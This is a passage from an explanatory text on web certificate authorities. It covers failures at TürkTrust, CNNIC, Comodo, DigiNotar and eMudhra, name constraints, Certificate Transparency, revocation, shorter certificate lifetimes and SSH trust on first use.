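In 2011 TürkTrust, a Turkish CA, meant to issue ordinary website certificates to two customers, but a software configuration error left the basic constraints wrong and turned both customers into CAs. One of the certificates was later used to issue a false certificate for Google's domains, which Chrome detected at the end of 2012. Browsers were checking the CA flag by then, but this one was set wrongly. A path-length limit of 0 in the CA certificate directly above the customers' certificates would have made browsers reject the false certificate.

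In 2013 an intermediate under the root of ANSSI, the French government's cybersecurity agency, signed certificates for gstatic.com, a Google domain. Its key was in a device that inspected encrypted traffic on a private network. Such a device does what Mallory did in the café, but with a real intermediate key it can produce a certificate that any browser will accept. Chrome's developers blocked the intermediate and then limited the agency to French domains.

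Two years later a similar device caused trouble for the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which runs China's national domain names. CNNIC had given an intermediate certificate to MCS Holdings, an Egyptian company, which installed the certificate's key in a device for intercepting traffic. The device then produced false certificates for Google's domains. CNNIC said its contract allowed MCS to issue certificates only for domains MCS had registered.

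That contract described a name constraint, but CNNIC hadn't put one in the certificate. Browsers couldn't check the contract, so they accepted whatever MCS's device signed. If CNNIC had listed MCS's domains in the certificate, browsers that enforced name constraints would have rejected the false certificates. Chrome's developers removed CNNIC's root, but they accepted its existing website certificates for a limited time so that those sites didn't stop working at once.

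In 2014, an intermediate belonging to the Indian government's National Informatics Centre issued an unknown number of bad certificates. According to Chromium, its developers blocked the intermediate and restricted the Indian root above it to some of India's domains. Like the French restriction, this was a name constraint that a browser maker imposed after bad certificates had been issued. Neither root had needed to be trusted for Google's domains. Such limits would have helped less with DigiNotar, a commercial Dutch CA with its own customers, because intruders broke into the CA itself in 2011.

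### Why so few intermediates have name constraints

People have long wanted to use name constraints more widely. Palmer (2011) wrote in *Name constraints* that they would reduce, for example, a Swedish CA's ability to sign a certificate for one of Google's domains. In the same e-mail discussion, Hodges (2011) asked in *Name constraints* whether a large collection of web certificates really contained only two that used them.

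Two years later, Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues (2013), in *Analysis of the HTTPS Certificate Ecosystem*, scanned the internet 110 times over 14 months and identified more than 1,800 entities in the system of web authorities. Very few had name constraints.

The situation had hardly changed by October 2025. Slides in CA/Browser Forum's *Discussion* (2025) count 1,719 intermediate certificates that Chrome accepts, of which 12, or about 0.7%, have name constraints. Nine of those 12 contain the same key, so there are four distinct keys, belonging to three CA owners. Only about 150 current website certificates, roughly one in nine million, come from these intermediates. The number of independent organisations behind the other 1,707 is smaller than that, since one company may hold the keys to many intermediates, but almost any intermediate on the web can still vouch for any site.

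Money is part of the reason. Hodges suspected that CAs disliked the limits because a customer might register a name that the CA had no permission to cover and take its business elsewhere. CAs also have little to gain from selling constrained intermediates. *A survey and analysis of TLS interception mechanisms and motivations* (2020) explains that a company with one could issue certificates for all its own subdomains instead of buying them from the CA.

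Poor software support also discouraged the use of name constraints. The standard tells CAs to mark them as critical, so a browser that can't process them must reject the chain. A company that adopted them early could therefore have made its website unreachable for some visitors. Marking them as non-critical would have avoided that, but browsers without support would then have ignored the limit. CAs had little reason to use constraints until browsers enforced them, and because CAs hardly used them, browser makers had little reason to do so.

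*Delegation and Revocation, the Missing Links in the Web's Chain of Trust* (2019) cites research by Liang and colleagues in which Firefox was the only major browser that checked name constraints. It also describes a gap in the standard that could let a dishonest CA escape them. A constraint applies only if the certificate contains a name of the relevant type, but older browsers would also accept a website's name from the general-purpose "common name" field, which limits on domain names didn't cover. The 2020 survey found that not all browsers enforced constraints properly, but it described the situation as improving and pointed to BetterTLS, a set of tests from Netflix.

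Software can also be too strict. *X.509 Name Constraints and FreeIPA* (Tweedale, 2019) describes a customer whose CA certificate had reasonable constraints. The customer's certificate system refused to start because it rejected one of its own certificates as violating them, while another checking program accepted the same certificate.

The CA/Browser Forum's rules gave CAs one incentive to use constraints, on the reasoning that a CA with less power needed less supervision. CA/Browser Forum (2013) defined "technically constrained" intermediates, which are limited in both the names and the uses they can certify, and exempted them from the full independent audit. A later rule let these intermediates skip checking a website owner's list of approved CAs if the customer's contract allowed it.

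The 2025 slides recommend abolishing the category and its exemptions, on the grounds that they reduce transparency, weaken security and complicate the rules for very few certificates. They also point out that a CA confirms a customer's control of a domain when it creates the constrained intermediate, which may last for years, so the customer could sell the domain and still sign certificates for it. Ending the exemptions would mean closer supervision of the few constrained intermediates, but it would also remove one of the few incentives to constrain them.

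Name constraints remain useful where one organisation controls both ends of the chain. A company that runs a CA for its internal network can limit that CA to internal names, so that someone who steals its key can't use it to impersonate public websites to the company's staff. *Undocumented Windows Feature* (2021) gives this as the purpose of Netflix's tests. It also says that Let's Encrypt has sometimes excluded .mil, the US military's domain, presumably because of the military's special requirements.

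On the public web, browser makers have relied more on supervising CAs than on limiting their authority. For audit periods that begin on or after 1 July 2027, Mozilla will require CAs that issue website certificates to obtain a detailed report on how auditors tested their safeguards. Intermediates run by outside organizations will need reports of their own, and the CA that vouches for them must follow what those reports find.

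## When a certificate authority fails: Comodo, DigiNotar and eMudhra

Browser makers supervise CAs through rules, audits and incident reports, so they depend on CAs to notice and report problems. Comodo did so within days in March 2011, after an intruder obtained false certificates through one of its resellers. That summer DigiNotar discovered a break-in and kept it from the public for weeks. In October 2026 the Indian CA eMudhra learned from an outside researcher that, for almost 18 months, anyone with a laptop could have worked out eight of its private keys.

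### Comodo and the reseller

In 2011 Comodo was one of the largest CAs, and it left much of the checking to resellers. A reseller that does this checking is called a registration authority. It confirmed that a customer controlled a domain name and then ordered the certificate through an online account, and Comodo's systems signed it.

On 15 March an intruder used the account of a reseller in Italy to order nine certificates. They covered log-in pages at Google, Yahoo, Skype and Microsoft, as well as the site where Firefox users download add-ons. Anyone with one of these certificates who could divert a victim's traffic could impersonate the site it covered, like Mallory in the café.

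These certificates would pass a browser's checks because Comodo had signed them, the dates were current and the names matched the websites. Comodo could not restrict the reseller with a path-length limit or name constraint, because those limits go into a CA's certificate and the reseller had only a username and password. Only Comodo's ordering software could have limited what the reseller requested, and browsers cannot inspect that software. Alice therefore depended on the reseller, although its name appeared nowhere in the chain.

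Comodo noticed quickly, revoked the nine certificates and alerted the browser makers, who sent out updates that blocked those specific certificates. They did this because an attacker who controls a connection can often stop a browser from learning that a CA has revoked a certificate. Comodo traced the attack to internet addresses in Iran and found one of the certificates, for Yahoo, on a server there.

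Browser makers kept Comodo in their root stores. The company could tell them exactly which certificates were false, so they could block only those. Its size probably helped too, because removing it would have cut off many ordinary websites.

### DigiNotar and the missing records

DigiNotar was a much smaller CA, which Dutch notaries had founded in 1998. It issued website certificates, certificates for Dutch government services and digital signatures with the legal force of handwritten ones. The Dutch security company Fox-IT investigated the break-in there, and its final report, Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012), in *Black Tulip*, gives this sequence for 2011:

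- **17 June:** An intruder breaks into DigiNotar's public web servers and, over the next twelve days, moves into the office network.
- **1 July:** The intruder reaches the part of the network that contains the CA servers.
- **10 July:** After attempts that began on 2 July, the intruder issues the first false certificate.
- **19 July:** DigiNotar detects the break-in. It revokes the false certificates it knows about and hires a security firm, and by the end of the month it believes the problem is contained.
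- **28 August:** Somebody publishes a false DigiNotar certificate for google.com and all its subdomains, which DigiNotar has not revoked.
- **30 August:** DigiNotar calls in Fox-IT.

The CA servers stood in a physically secure room, on one of 24 separate sections of the network, and nobody could reach them directly from the internet. But the firewall between the sections had many exceptions, and the intruder tunnelled through one compromised machine after another until they gained remote desktop access to the CA servers.

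The intruder could use DigiNotar's private keys without stealing them. DigiNotar kept the keys in a hardware security module, which signs on request without revealing the key. Staff had to activate each key with a smartcard, and after that the intruder could send his own requests. DigiNotar could not show when anyone had used the cards, though one set, for shop payments, had reportedly stayed in a vault. Some servers had been signing lists of revoked certificates automatically, which required their keys to be active.

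The intruder gained full control of all eight of DigiNotar's CA servers, which stored the logs of their own activity, and he altered or deleted records. Fox-IT could therefore treat a suspicious entry as a sign of tampering, but the absence of such entries did not show that a server was untouched. The investigators identified 531 false certificates and warned that the list was incomplete. They also found serial numbers that were not in DigiNotar's official records, including some on the server for government certificates. The software may have allowed the intruder to copy a real certificate's serial number and dates and change only the key.

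After the Comodo breach, browser makers could block the nine fraudulent certificates. Nobody could list all the fraudulent certificates from DigiNotar, so every certificate from the affected CAs became doubtful, including those of honest customers. Hoogstraaten and colleagues concluded that the standards required DigiNotar to revoke all of them and software makers to remove the CAs from their lists of trusted CAs.

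### The attack on Google's users in Iran

The false Google certificate was in use for weeks before anyone published it. The attackers probably planted forged answers in the servers that look up website addresses, which sent people trying to reach Google to an impostor site. The site's certificate passed every check in the chain.

Fox-IT could estimate the number of victims because many browsers check with the CA whether a certificate has been revoked. Checks on this certificate came from 298,140 different IP addresses, 95% of them in Iran. Most of the addresses outside Iran that Fox-IT sampled belonged to services that hide a user's location. The number of addresses is only a rough guide to the number of people, because several people can share an address, one person can use several, and old browsers such as Internet Explorer 6 didn't make these checks.

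All those queries went to DigiNotar's own server, about a certificate that DigiNotar had never knowingly issued. An Iranian user, not DigiNotar, raised the alarm after Chrome rejected the certificate. Chrome did so because Google had built into the browser a list of the keys its own sites used.

DigiNotar discovered the break-in forty days before the certificate was published. If the company had disclosed it in July, browser makers could have acted before much of the spying happened. Browser makers eventually removed DigiNotar from their root stores, the Dutch state put its own director in charge of operations, and the company went bankrupt within weeks.

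Fox-IT found that one of the DigiNotar intruder's scripts contained a signature that investigators had also found after the Comodo attack. It also found several traces that pointed to Iran. If the same person carried out both attacks, he got much further at DigiNotar, which kept its logs on the machines he had taken over.

### eMudhra and the number four

eMudhra's trouble began without a break-in, on 30 April 2025, at a key ceremony, the formal procedure in which a CA creates its keys.

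The faulty keys were for elliptic-curve cryptography, an alternative to RSA. The private key is a number, d. To get the public key, software adds together d copies of a published point on a curve, G, which gives d × G. Software can do this quickly even when d is enormous, but nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from d × G to d. The security depends on d being a random number of up to 116 digits.

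According to Mahadik (2026), in *eMudhra security incident*, the company's full report in November counted 16 key pairs from that ceremony, eight for elliptic curves and eight for RSA. Help Net Security's *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone* gives 24 intermediates, a figure from Mozilla's earlier report. Both accounts agree that eight were weak. They became weak in the following way:

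1. eMudhra's hardware modules generated proper keys.
2. The company planned to move them to another manufacturer's modules for a new site in the United States. Its staff wrote their own Python script for the transfer and switched off the original module's officially approved security mode.
3. The script encrypted each key, unwrapped it again and read the result back. For the elliptic-curve keys, one faulty line kept only the first byte of the number, so the copy could not be larger than 255.
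4. The weak copies had labels much like those of the originals, and staff picked the copies when they prepared the certificates.

To find such a key, an attacker calculates 1 × G, 2 × G, 3 × G and so on until the result matches the public key in the certificate. ABP Live's *eMudhra Apologises For Weak Crypto Keys, Announces Independent Security Review* lists the eight private keys as 4, 56, 66, 115, 155, 156, 230 and 237. The first takes four steps to find and the last takes 237. The security researcher Scott Helme recovered all eight on his laptop in less than a second.

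The public keys looked normal, because 4 × G has coordinates as long as any other point's. eMudhra signed certificates for all eight keys with its root. Sectigo, which was Comodo's certificate business until it changed its name in 2018, cross-signed them in May 2025, giving them a second route to a widely accepted root. Six of the eight intermediates could issue certificates for any website, and the other two were for signing software.

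As in the DigiNotar case, false certificates would have passed every check in the chain. But DigiNotar's intruder needed weeks of work inside the company's network, while eMudhra's private keys were effectively public from the day the certificates appeared.

### The warning in June 2025

Another CA, Sectigo, had noticed a problem only weeks after the ceremony. Each CA signs lists of the certificates it has revoked, and on 29 May 2025 eMudhra published the first lists for six new intermediates. The signatures didn't match the keys in the intermediates' certificates. Sectigo e-mailed a warning on 3 June, but eMudhra's mail filter quarantined it. Sectigo wrote again two days later, and eMudhra published corrected lists on 6 June.

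eMudhra gave this account in Mozilla Bugzilla's *eMudhra* (2025), an entry in the public tracker where Mozilla follows up CA failures. The company blamed a manual process that had used the wrong keys. It promised to automate the process, to check every new list against the intermediate's certificate and to look through quarantined mail daily. Mozilla closed the case as fixed.

The names of the six intermediates match the series that eMudhra created at the April ceremony, and Mozilla Bugzilla's *eMudhra* (2026), the entry for the later crisis, links back to this one. Most likely, staff had signed the lists with the strong original keys, while the certificates contained the weak copies. If so, the mismatch was the only outward sign that two sets of keys existed, and eMudhra removed it by re-signing the lists with the weak keys. The new automatic check would have approved those signatures because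 they matched the certificates.

Nobody seems to have asked why there was a second set of keys. Replacing them would have taken little work at that point, since the six intermediates hadn't issued any website certificates.

### What two rounds of audits missed

eMudhra also passed two rounds of audits under WebTrust, the main auditing scheme for CAs, while the weak certificates were public. iTnews (2026) quotes the company's admission that "nothing in the ceremony tested CA key strength" or compared the certified keys with the originals. eMudhra pointed out that the rules browser makers impose on CAs didn't require such a test. An auditor who checks whether a CA has followed the rules can easily miss a danger that the rules don't cover.

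Yet the test needed nothing from eMudhra. On 17 October 2026 a researcher who goes by Wayne found the weak keys while checking the database of CA certificates that browser makers share. He proved that he had the eight private keys by signing the message "We have a problem here – Wayne" with each one, and sent the results to Apple, Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and eMudhra. Sectigo, the auditors and the browser makers could all have run the same check in 2025.

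On 19 October eMudhra assured Mozilla that its eight RSA keys from the ceremony were unaffected, because they had gone through a different part of the script. On 7 November it revoked them too, after finding that the secret parts of the keys had passed through the ceremony computer's ordinary memory, outside the protection of the hardware modules. Wayne's method could not have uncovered this, because a strong key looks the same from outside whether or not somebody has copied it.

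### Browsers and everything else

Browser makers reacted far faster than they could have in 2011. According to OKDIARIO's *La clave secreta era el número 4* (2026), a Spanish news report, Google received Wayne's message at 18:05 UTC and published a block for Chrome at 19:45. Mozilla finished blocking the intermediates in Firefox just under three hours after receiving its own notice. Neither browser needed a restart, because both regularly download lists of bad certificates. eMudhra revoked the certificates the next day, Apple blocked them on 19 October and Microsoft on 20 October.

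Much other software has no such list. iTnews found that curl, a tool for fetching web pages that comes with every Mac, still accepted the compromised chain after Apple's block. On a Mac, curl relies on a file of root certificates and doesn't check whether a CA has revoked an intermediate. Dennis Jackson of Mozilla suggested deleting two roots from the file, eMudhra's own and the Sectigo root behind the cross-signatures. Deleting only eMudhra's would have left the route through Sectigo open, but deleting Sectigo's as well risked cutting off sites that had nothing to do with eMudhra. Apple later removed both routes in updates to macOS.

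Other programs needed separate fixes. The developers of the Go programming language changed its certificate checker to reject the eight intermediates, but Free Press Journal's *Why Did Apple, Google, Microsoft, & Mozilla Block Certificates* notes that applications written in Go are safe only once their makers rebuild them. Cloudflare, whose network sits in front of many websites, warned that a successful browser test didn't show that a background service was safe. It also told customers not to switch off certificate checks to get past the resulting errors.

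Cloudflare then measured how much software still accepted the weak keys. In the week after 21 October, its systems logged about 22,000 attempted connections to servers whose certificates depended on those keys. Two-thirds were to test sites set up to check for the flaw. About 160 connections stood out because the certificates named other organisations' domains, some of them for household devices. Cloudflare thought these servers presented such a certificate by default, and it saw no sign of spying. Every connection that checked the certificate failed.

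The company also added two invisible requests to some of the pages it uses to tell people from bots. One went to a server with an eMudhra certificate and the other, for comparison, to a server with a normal one. After 50 million probes, it found that most up-to-date browsers were safe. Android's WebView, which displays web pages inside other apps, still accepted the eMudhra certificate in 30% to 40% of cases, even though Google had sent Android devices a block on 19 October. On large networks, more than half the probes succeeded.

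Those percentages don't describe phones in general. Cloudflare warned that the traffic on these pages was heavily skewed and contained unconfirmed bots, that only software running JavaScript produced a probe, and that it had changed the set-up several times while measuring. The results are still good evidence that some software kept accepting the keys well after the major browsers had blocked them.

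It is uncertain whether anyone used the keys before October 2026. Chrome expects website certificates to appear in public logs, and Singh's *Eight eMudhra certificate authority keys compromised* cites a report that the logs contained no certificates from the six website intermediates before Chrome blocked them. An attacker who targeted an app or a payment terminal could have used an unlogged certificate. India's technology ministry called the effect on Indian websites "very limited," but Hindustan Times' *Centre orders probe as Indian firm's key-making error leaves holes* points out that the ministry didn't explain how it knew.

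### Losing the rest of the roots

Blocking eight certificates didn't settle what to do about eMudhra itself. The company's other intermediates under the same root had working customers, and none of its other roots had vouched for the weak keys. Over the next few weeks the browser makers decided against it, on different timetables:

| Company | Eight weak intermediates | eMudhra's roots |
|---|---|---|
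| Google | Blocked on 17 October | Removal of the root above the weak keys set for 27 October; under an older root, no default trust for certificates dated after 16 November |
| Mozilla | Blocked on 17 October | Removal of the root above the weak keys; older certificates under other roots can run until they expire |
| Apple | Blocked on 19 October | End of trust in all remaining certificates on 30 November, according to eMudhra |
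| Microsoft | Blocked on 20 October | Removal of all ten remaining roots from 16 November |

Google said it took its second step because eMudhra had given unsatisfactory answers about how it handled its keys. Nobody had shown that the remaining keys were weak, but Google now doubted that the company knew enough about its own procedures to vouch for them. The withdrawn assurance about the RSA keys supports that judgment.

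These decisions also hurt customers. One company in the United States had about 30,000 certificates under the root that Google and Mozilla removed. Firefox users complained that two Indian government websites no longer loaded, and Mozilla's staff filed the complaints under the eMudhra case. On 22 October, eMudhra decided to leave the global website-certificate business, which made up about 1% of its revenue, according to Biometric Update's *eMudhra cryptographic failure raises questions about digital identity trust*. A company has little reason to spend heavily on protecting such a small business, even when its keys can be used to certify any website.

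### Removal for repeated misconduct

CAs usually lose their place in a root store after a series of smaller failures. Mozilla and Google dropped the related CAs WoSign and StartCom in 2016 and 2017. Google's engineers then concluded that Symantec, at the time one of the biggest CAs, had let outside companies order certificates without supervising them properly, much as Comodo had. They estimated that at least 30,000 certificates were doubtful, while Symantec admitted to 127. Chrome stopped accepting Symantec's old certificates in stages during 2018.

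Google dropped Entrust in 2024, and Google's *[INFORMATIONAL] Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store* gives the reason as "a consistent pattern of unmet commitments." In May 2025 it announced that it would also drop Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) says that a CA's value to Chrome's users must exceed the risk of keeping it. When something goes wrong, Google expects the CA to show that it is improving. A CA can therefore lose its place in the root store even if nobody has ever used its certificates in an attack.

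Misconduct of this kind usually leaves time to remove a CA gradually. In the Entrust case, Chrome went on accepting certificates that had entered the public logs before a cut-off date and refused later ones by default, which gave websites time to find another supplier. Chrome used the log date because a CA can backdate its certificates, as WoSign had done. Companies could override the limit on their own computers. A cut-off date would not have worked for DigiNotar, because the certificates it had already issued were in doubt.

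Removal also moves customers to the CAs that remain. Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert, a competitor, and Sectigo bought Entrust's in early 2025. According to Free Press Journal's *eMudhra Apologises After Weak Keys Expose Eight Certificate Authorities* (2026), eMudhra is offering its customers replacement certificates from Sectigo, the company that cross-signed the weak keys. As the surviving CAs grow, more websites would stop working if a browser maker had to remove one of them.

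## Public logs and revocation: checking the authorities after the fact

A browser maker can act against a bad CA only after learning what went wrong, which took weeks after the DigiNotar break-in. That attack and others like it led a team at Google to develop Certificate Transparency, which puts website certificates on public lists that a CA cannot edit. After a false certificate is discovered, the CA still has to revoke it and browsers have to learn that it was revoked, which has proved harder than discovering it.

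### How a certificate gets into a log

Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*, set out the design. A log is a public list that anyone can read and that only ever grows. When Carol orders a certificate for her website, this happens:

1. The CA signs a "precertificate", which has the same contents as the planned certificate plus a field that makes browsers reject it. It sends this to several logs, along with the chain that leads to a root.
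2. Each log checks that the chain ends at a root it recognises. This keeps out junk and identifies the CA responsible, but the log doesn't check whether the CA was right to approve Carol's request.
3. The log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the entry within a fixed period. Chrome's policy allows 24 hours.
4. The CA puts the timestamps into the final certificate, signs it and sends it to Carol.
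5. Alice's browser checks the chain as before, then checks the timestamps with the logs' public keys. Browsers typically want timestamps from at least two logs.
6. Monitors, which are services that read every new entry, look for certificates that a website's owner didn't order.

A CA is as responsible for an improper precertificate as for an improper certificate, so it cannot excuse the precertificate by saying that it never issued the final certificate.

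### Proving that an entry is in the log

If nobody could check a log's promises, Alice would just have one more party to trust. Logs therefore keep their entries in a Merkle tree, a structure built from hashes, which are short fingerprints of data.

Suppose a log contains eight certificates. The log hashes each one to get H1 to H8. It then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives H12, H34, H56 and H78. Doing the same again gives H1234 and H5678, and a third round gives a single top hash. The log signs this top hash together with the time and number of entries.

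To prove that certificate 4 is present, the log supplies three hashes: H3, H12 and H5678. Anyone with the certificate can do the rest:

1. Hash the certificate to get H4.
2. Combine H3 and H4 to get H34.
3. Combine H12 and H34 to get H1234.
4. Combine H1234 and H5678, and compare the result with the signed top hash.

If the root hash computed from the proof matches the one the log published, the certificate is in the log. To fake the proof, a dishonest operator would need different data that produced the same hashes, and nobody knows how to find any.

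Each extra hash in the proof doubles the number of entries it can cover. Three hashes are enough for eight entries, 20 for about a million and 30 for a billion. Each hash is 32 bytes, so the proof for a log of a billion certificates is 960 bytes long.

A second kind of proof shows that the log still contains all its earlier entries, unaltered. Suppose a monitor saved the top hash, H1234, when the log had four entries. The log now has eight and supplies H5678. The monitor combines the two hashes and checks the result against the new top hash. If the operator had changed or deleted any of the first four certificates, the result would not match. Other log sizes need a few more hashes, but a log of a billion entries never needs more than 31.

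A dishonest operator could still keep two versions of the log, each of which would pass every test on its own, and show one to Alice and the other to the monitors. Laurie and colleagues wanted everyone who uses logs to compare the top hashes they have seen, since two conflicting signed hashes would prove misconduct that the operator couldn't deny. They left the method of comparison to a later document. Alice's browser also accepts a timestamp without waiting for proof that the operator has added the certificate to the log as promised, which is one reason to require more than one log.

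In practice, logs have failed through accidents. According to Cloudflare, a single wrong bit has disqualified a log, and its own logs had a long outage in November 2023 when their data centre lost power. Only six organisations ran logs when Cloudflare wrote this. A newer design, which Let's Encrypt announced in 2024, issues the timestamp only after adding the entry. This takes a few seconds longer, but a log can no longer issue a timestamp and then fail to add the entry.

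### Someone has to look

Certificate Transparency doesn't stop a CA from signing a certificate that Alice's bank never requested, and the timestamps in the certificate don't show that the bank asked for it. But the bank can now find out, usually within a day. With Certificate Transparency, DigiNotar's intruder would have had to either log the false certificates where Google could see them or keep them out of the logs, in which case today's main browsers would reject them. Investigators would also have had a list that he couldn't alter.

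All this depends on somebody reading the logs, which is tedious. Since 2019 Cloudflare has offered to email customers whenever a certificate for their domain appears. Yang and Nakarikanti report in *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available* that the service covered more than 650,000 domains, and that most of its alerts were about routine renewals Cloudflare itself had ordered, up to six a year for a single certificate. One customer who turned the alerts off said, "I wasn't even actually reading them by the end."

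In August 2026, Cloudflare released a fix that records a hash of the public key whenever Cloudflare creates a key for a customer's certificate. If a certificate with that key appears in a log, Cloudflare doesn't e-mail the customer, but it still does for any other certificate. The filter is safe as long as nobody else has the private key, because an attacker can't use a certificate without it.

Cloudflare had already missed some suspicious certificates for its own address, 1.1.1.1. Fina, the small Croatian CA, wrongly certified that address twelve times between February 2024 and August 2025, according to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025). Fina said its staff had entered the wrong address during internal tests. The certificates would have looked odd to anyone who opened them, since one named a fictional company, TEST D.D., and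 most of the domain names in them didn't exist.

All twelve certificates went into public logs, but the first public report came on 1 September 2025, more than 18 months after the first certificate. Fina had revoked five within 33 minutes and four more after three to six weeks. The other three stayed valid until 4 September, the day after Cloudflare complained.

Few companies were better placed than Cloudflare to notice, because it runs both logs and a monitor. But its alerts didn't work for certificates that named an IP address. It also ordered too many certificates to review by hand, and its alerts were so noisy that it hadn't switched them on for all its domains. Its staff misjudged two reports from outsiders, on 2 and 3 September. A message to a public mailing list finally got a response in 34 minutes.

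Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates, and called their discovery "a lucky one." Most programs that look up website addresses through 1.1.1.1 don't require timestamps, so those that trusted Fina would also have accepted an unlogged certificate. Because some software doesn't require timestamps, it is also uncertain whether anyone exploited eMudhra's weak keys.

### Why revocation leaks

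When a certificate is false, or its owner has lost the private key, the CA is supposed to revoke it, in some cases within 24 hours. Browsers traditionally learned of revocations either by downloading the CA's signed list of revoked certificates or by asking the CA about a specific certificate, using a system called OCSP. Fox-IT counted DigiNotar's victims from OCSP queries.

OCSP queries travelled unencrypted, so eavesdroppers could see which site a person was visiting. The queries also added 100 to 300 milliseconds to a connection. An attacker could record a response confirming that a certificate was good and replay it for up to a week after the CA had revoked the certificate. OCSP became optional for CAs in March 2024, and Let's Encrypt shut down its service in August 2025.

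Browser makers now send out their own lists of revoked certificates. Chrome's covers a small selection of dangerous ones, and Google can update it several times a day. Firefox's, called CRLite, aims to cover all revoked certificates, and Mozilla uses the public logs to compile it. It updates every 12 hours, and each user downloads about 300 kilobytes a day.

None of these lists helps if nobody revokes the certificate. In *Private Key Leaks in the Wild*, Ferry, Valadon and colleagues tested how often certificates go unrevoked after a key leaks. They work at Google and at GitGuardian, which searches for passwords and keys published by mistake. They started with 945,560 private keys that had leaked since 2021 through GitHub, where programmers share code, and DockerHub, where they share ready-made software packages. They then worked out the matching public keys and looked for them in Google's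 archive of the certificate logs.

The archive contained 42,690 of the keys, and many of the rest had probably never protected a website. In September 2025, 2,622 of the matched keys still had a valid certificate. The researchers found only 80 certificates that CAs had revoked, and the CAs gave a compromised key as the reason for just three of them. About a fifth of the valid certificates whose keys had leaked on GitHub had been exposed for two years or more.

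The researchers sent the owners more than 4,300 e-mails and had received 54 replies by October. Even companies they had identified with near certainty answered only 36% of the time. They then submitted 2,193 certificates to the CAs, which had agreed to revoke certificates directly.

By January 2026, 58% of the 2,622 certificates had expired and 18.5% appeared as revoked. Some of the expired ones may also have been revoked, because the researchers' tool checks the expiry date first. Expiry dealt with most of the certificates without anyone finding the owner, and many of the revocations came only because researchers had spent months pressing for them.

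### Shorter lifetimes

Revocation fails if the owner, the CA or the browser doesn't act. Expiry only requires the browser to check the date, which browsers do reliably. That was one of the main arguments for the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), which cuts the maximum lifetime of website certificates in stages. Twenty-five CAs voted for it, five abstained and none opposed it. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla also voted for it.

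| Date of issue | Maximum lifetime |
|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

The ballot also shortens how long a CA may rely on an earlier check that a customer controls a domain, from 398 days to 10. A certificate is accurate when the CA issues it, but if the domain later changes owners, the old owner may still have a working certificate for it.

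Let's Encrypt is shortening certificate lifetimes faster than the rules require. Its standard certificates last 90 days, and it plans to cut that to 64 days on 10 February 2027 (*64-Day Certificate Lifetimes Coming Feb 2027*, 2026) and to 45 days by 2028. Customers can also choose six-day certificates. These expire sooner than a replayed OCSP response could, so revoking them would add little.

Under the 47-day limit, a website has to renew its certificate about eight times a year, and companies that still renew by hand risk taking their own sites offline. TechTarget's *TLS certificate lifetime changes* cites a CyberArk survey in which 72% of organisations had at least one certificate-related outage in the previous year, before the new limits began. CyberArk sells certificate-management software, so it has an interest in the problem. More renewals also mean more log entries for monitors to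 check.

Short certificate lifetimes don't help if the owner renews with the same key. Ferry and colleagues found one leaked key that was used in 4,614 certificates over three years. Short lifetimes also do little against an intruder who controls a CA, since he can sign a new certificate whenever the old one expires. Even a 47-day lifetime is long compared with the few weeks in which attackers spied on Google's users in Iran.

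### Building the log into the certificate

Large quantum computers could one day break the signatures that certificates use. Quantum-safe signatures are much bigger, and each connection carries several signatures, including one for every log timestamp. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) proposes Merkle Tree Certificates to keep connections fast. A CA would put a large batch of certificates into a tree and sign only the top hash. Carol's website would send Alice's browser a short proof that its entry is in the tree. For a tree of a million certificates, the proof needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

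At present a CA can sign a certificate and leave it out of the logs, and any program that doesn't require log timestamps will accept it. But a Merkle Tree Certificate is itself the proof of presence in the public tree, so a CA can't issue one in secret.

Google and Cloudflare are testing the idea, with an ordinary certificate behind each connection in case something fails. Google plans to involve existing log operators in the first quarter of 2027 and to open a separate root store to other CAs in the third quarter. Google's later *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* reports that most other major browsers have announced support.

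Ordinary certificates will continue to work alongside the new ones. An attacker who obtains an ordinary certificate could therefore still use it against a site that has switched, unless the site tells browsers to accept only the new kind. Google plans to offer that option in the third quarter of 2027.

Google is also considering public records of how each CA checked that a customer controlled a domain. The logs showed that Fina had signed certificates for 1.1.1.1, but not whether it had checked who controlled the address. With such records, outsiders could repeat the check.

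## Remembering a key instead of asking an authority

Root stores, logs and revocation lists all make Alice rely on a third party. Her software can do without one if it remembers Carol's key from an earlier connection. This approach is called trust on first use. The software accepts whatever key it sees at the first contact, stores it, and warns her if it later sees a different one. The best-known example is SSH (Secure Shell), a protocol that programmers and administrators use to log in to remote computers.

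### How SSH remembers a server

When Alice connects to a server over SSH, the server sends its public key, or host key, and her software looks in a file on her own computer. Neef and Wisiol (2022), in *Oh SSH-it, what's my fingerprint?*, describe three possible results:

1. The file contains the same key for that server. The connection goes ahead and Alice notices nothing.
2. The file contains no key for that server. The software shows her a fingerprint of the new key and asks whether to continue. If she types "yes", it saves the key.
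3. The file contains a different key for that server. The software prints a large warning and breaks off the connection.

In the second case Alice should get the correct fingerprint by another route, perhaps by phoning the server's administrator, and compare the two. If she types "yes" without checking, she is betting that Mallory isn't intercepting this first connection, and that the key will change so rarely that she can investigate every change.

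Alice's first connection to a server is usually safe from impersonation. If she connects 1,000 times without storing the server's key, Mallory has 1,000 chances to impersonate it. If she stores the key, he has to impersonate the server the first time and intercept every later connection, because the real server's key would otherwise set off a warning that the key has changed.

A typing mistake can also make the first contact unsafe. *Why Key Fingerprints are Important* describes how its writer, who seldom checked fingerprints, misspelled the address of the software site SourceForge as "soruceforge". The server at that address presented a key, the writer typed "yes" to accept it, and the server asked for a password. A malicious server can record any password it receives this way.

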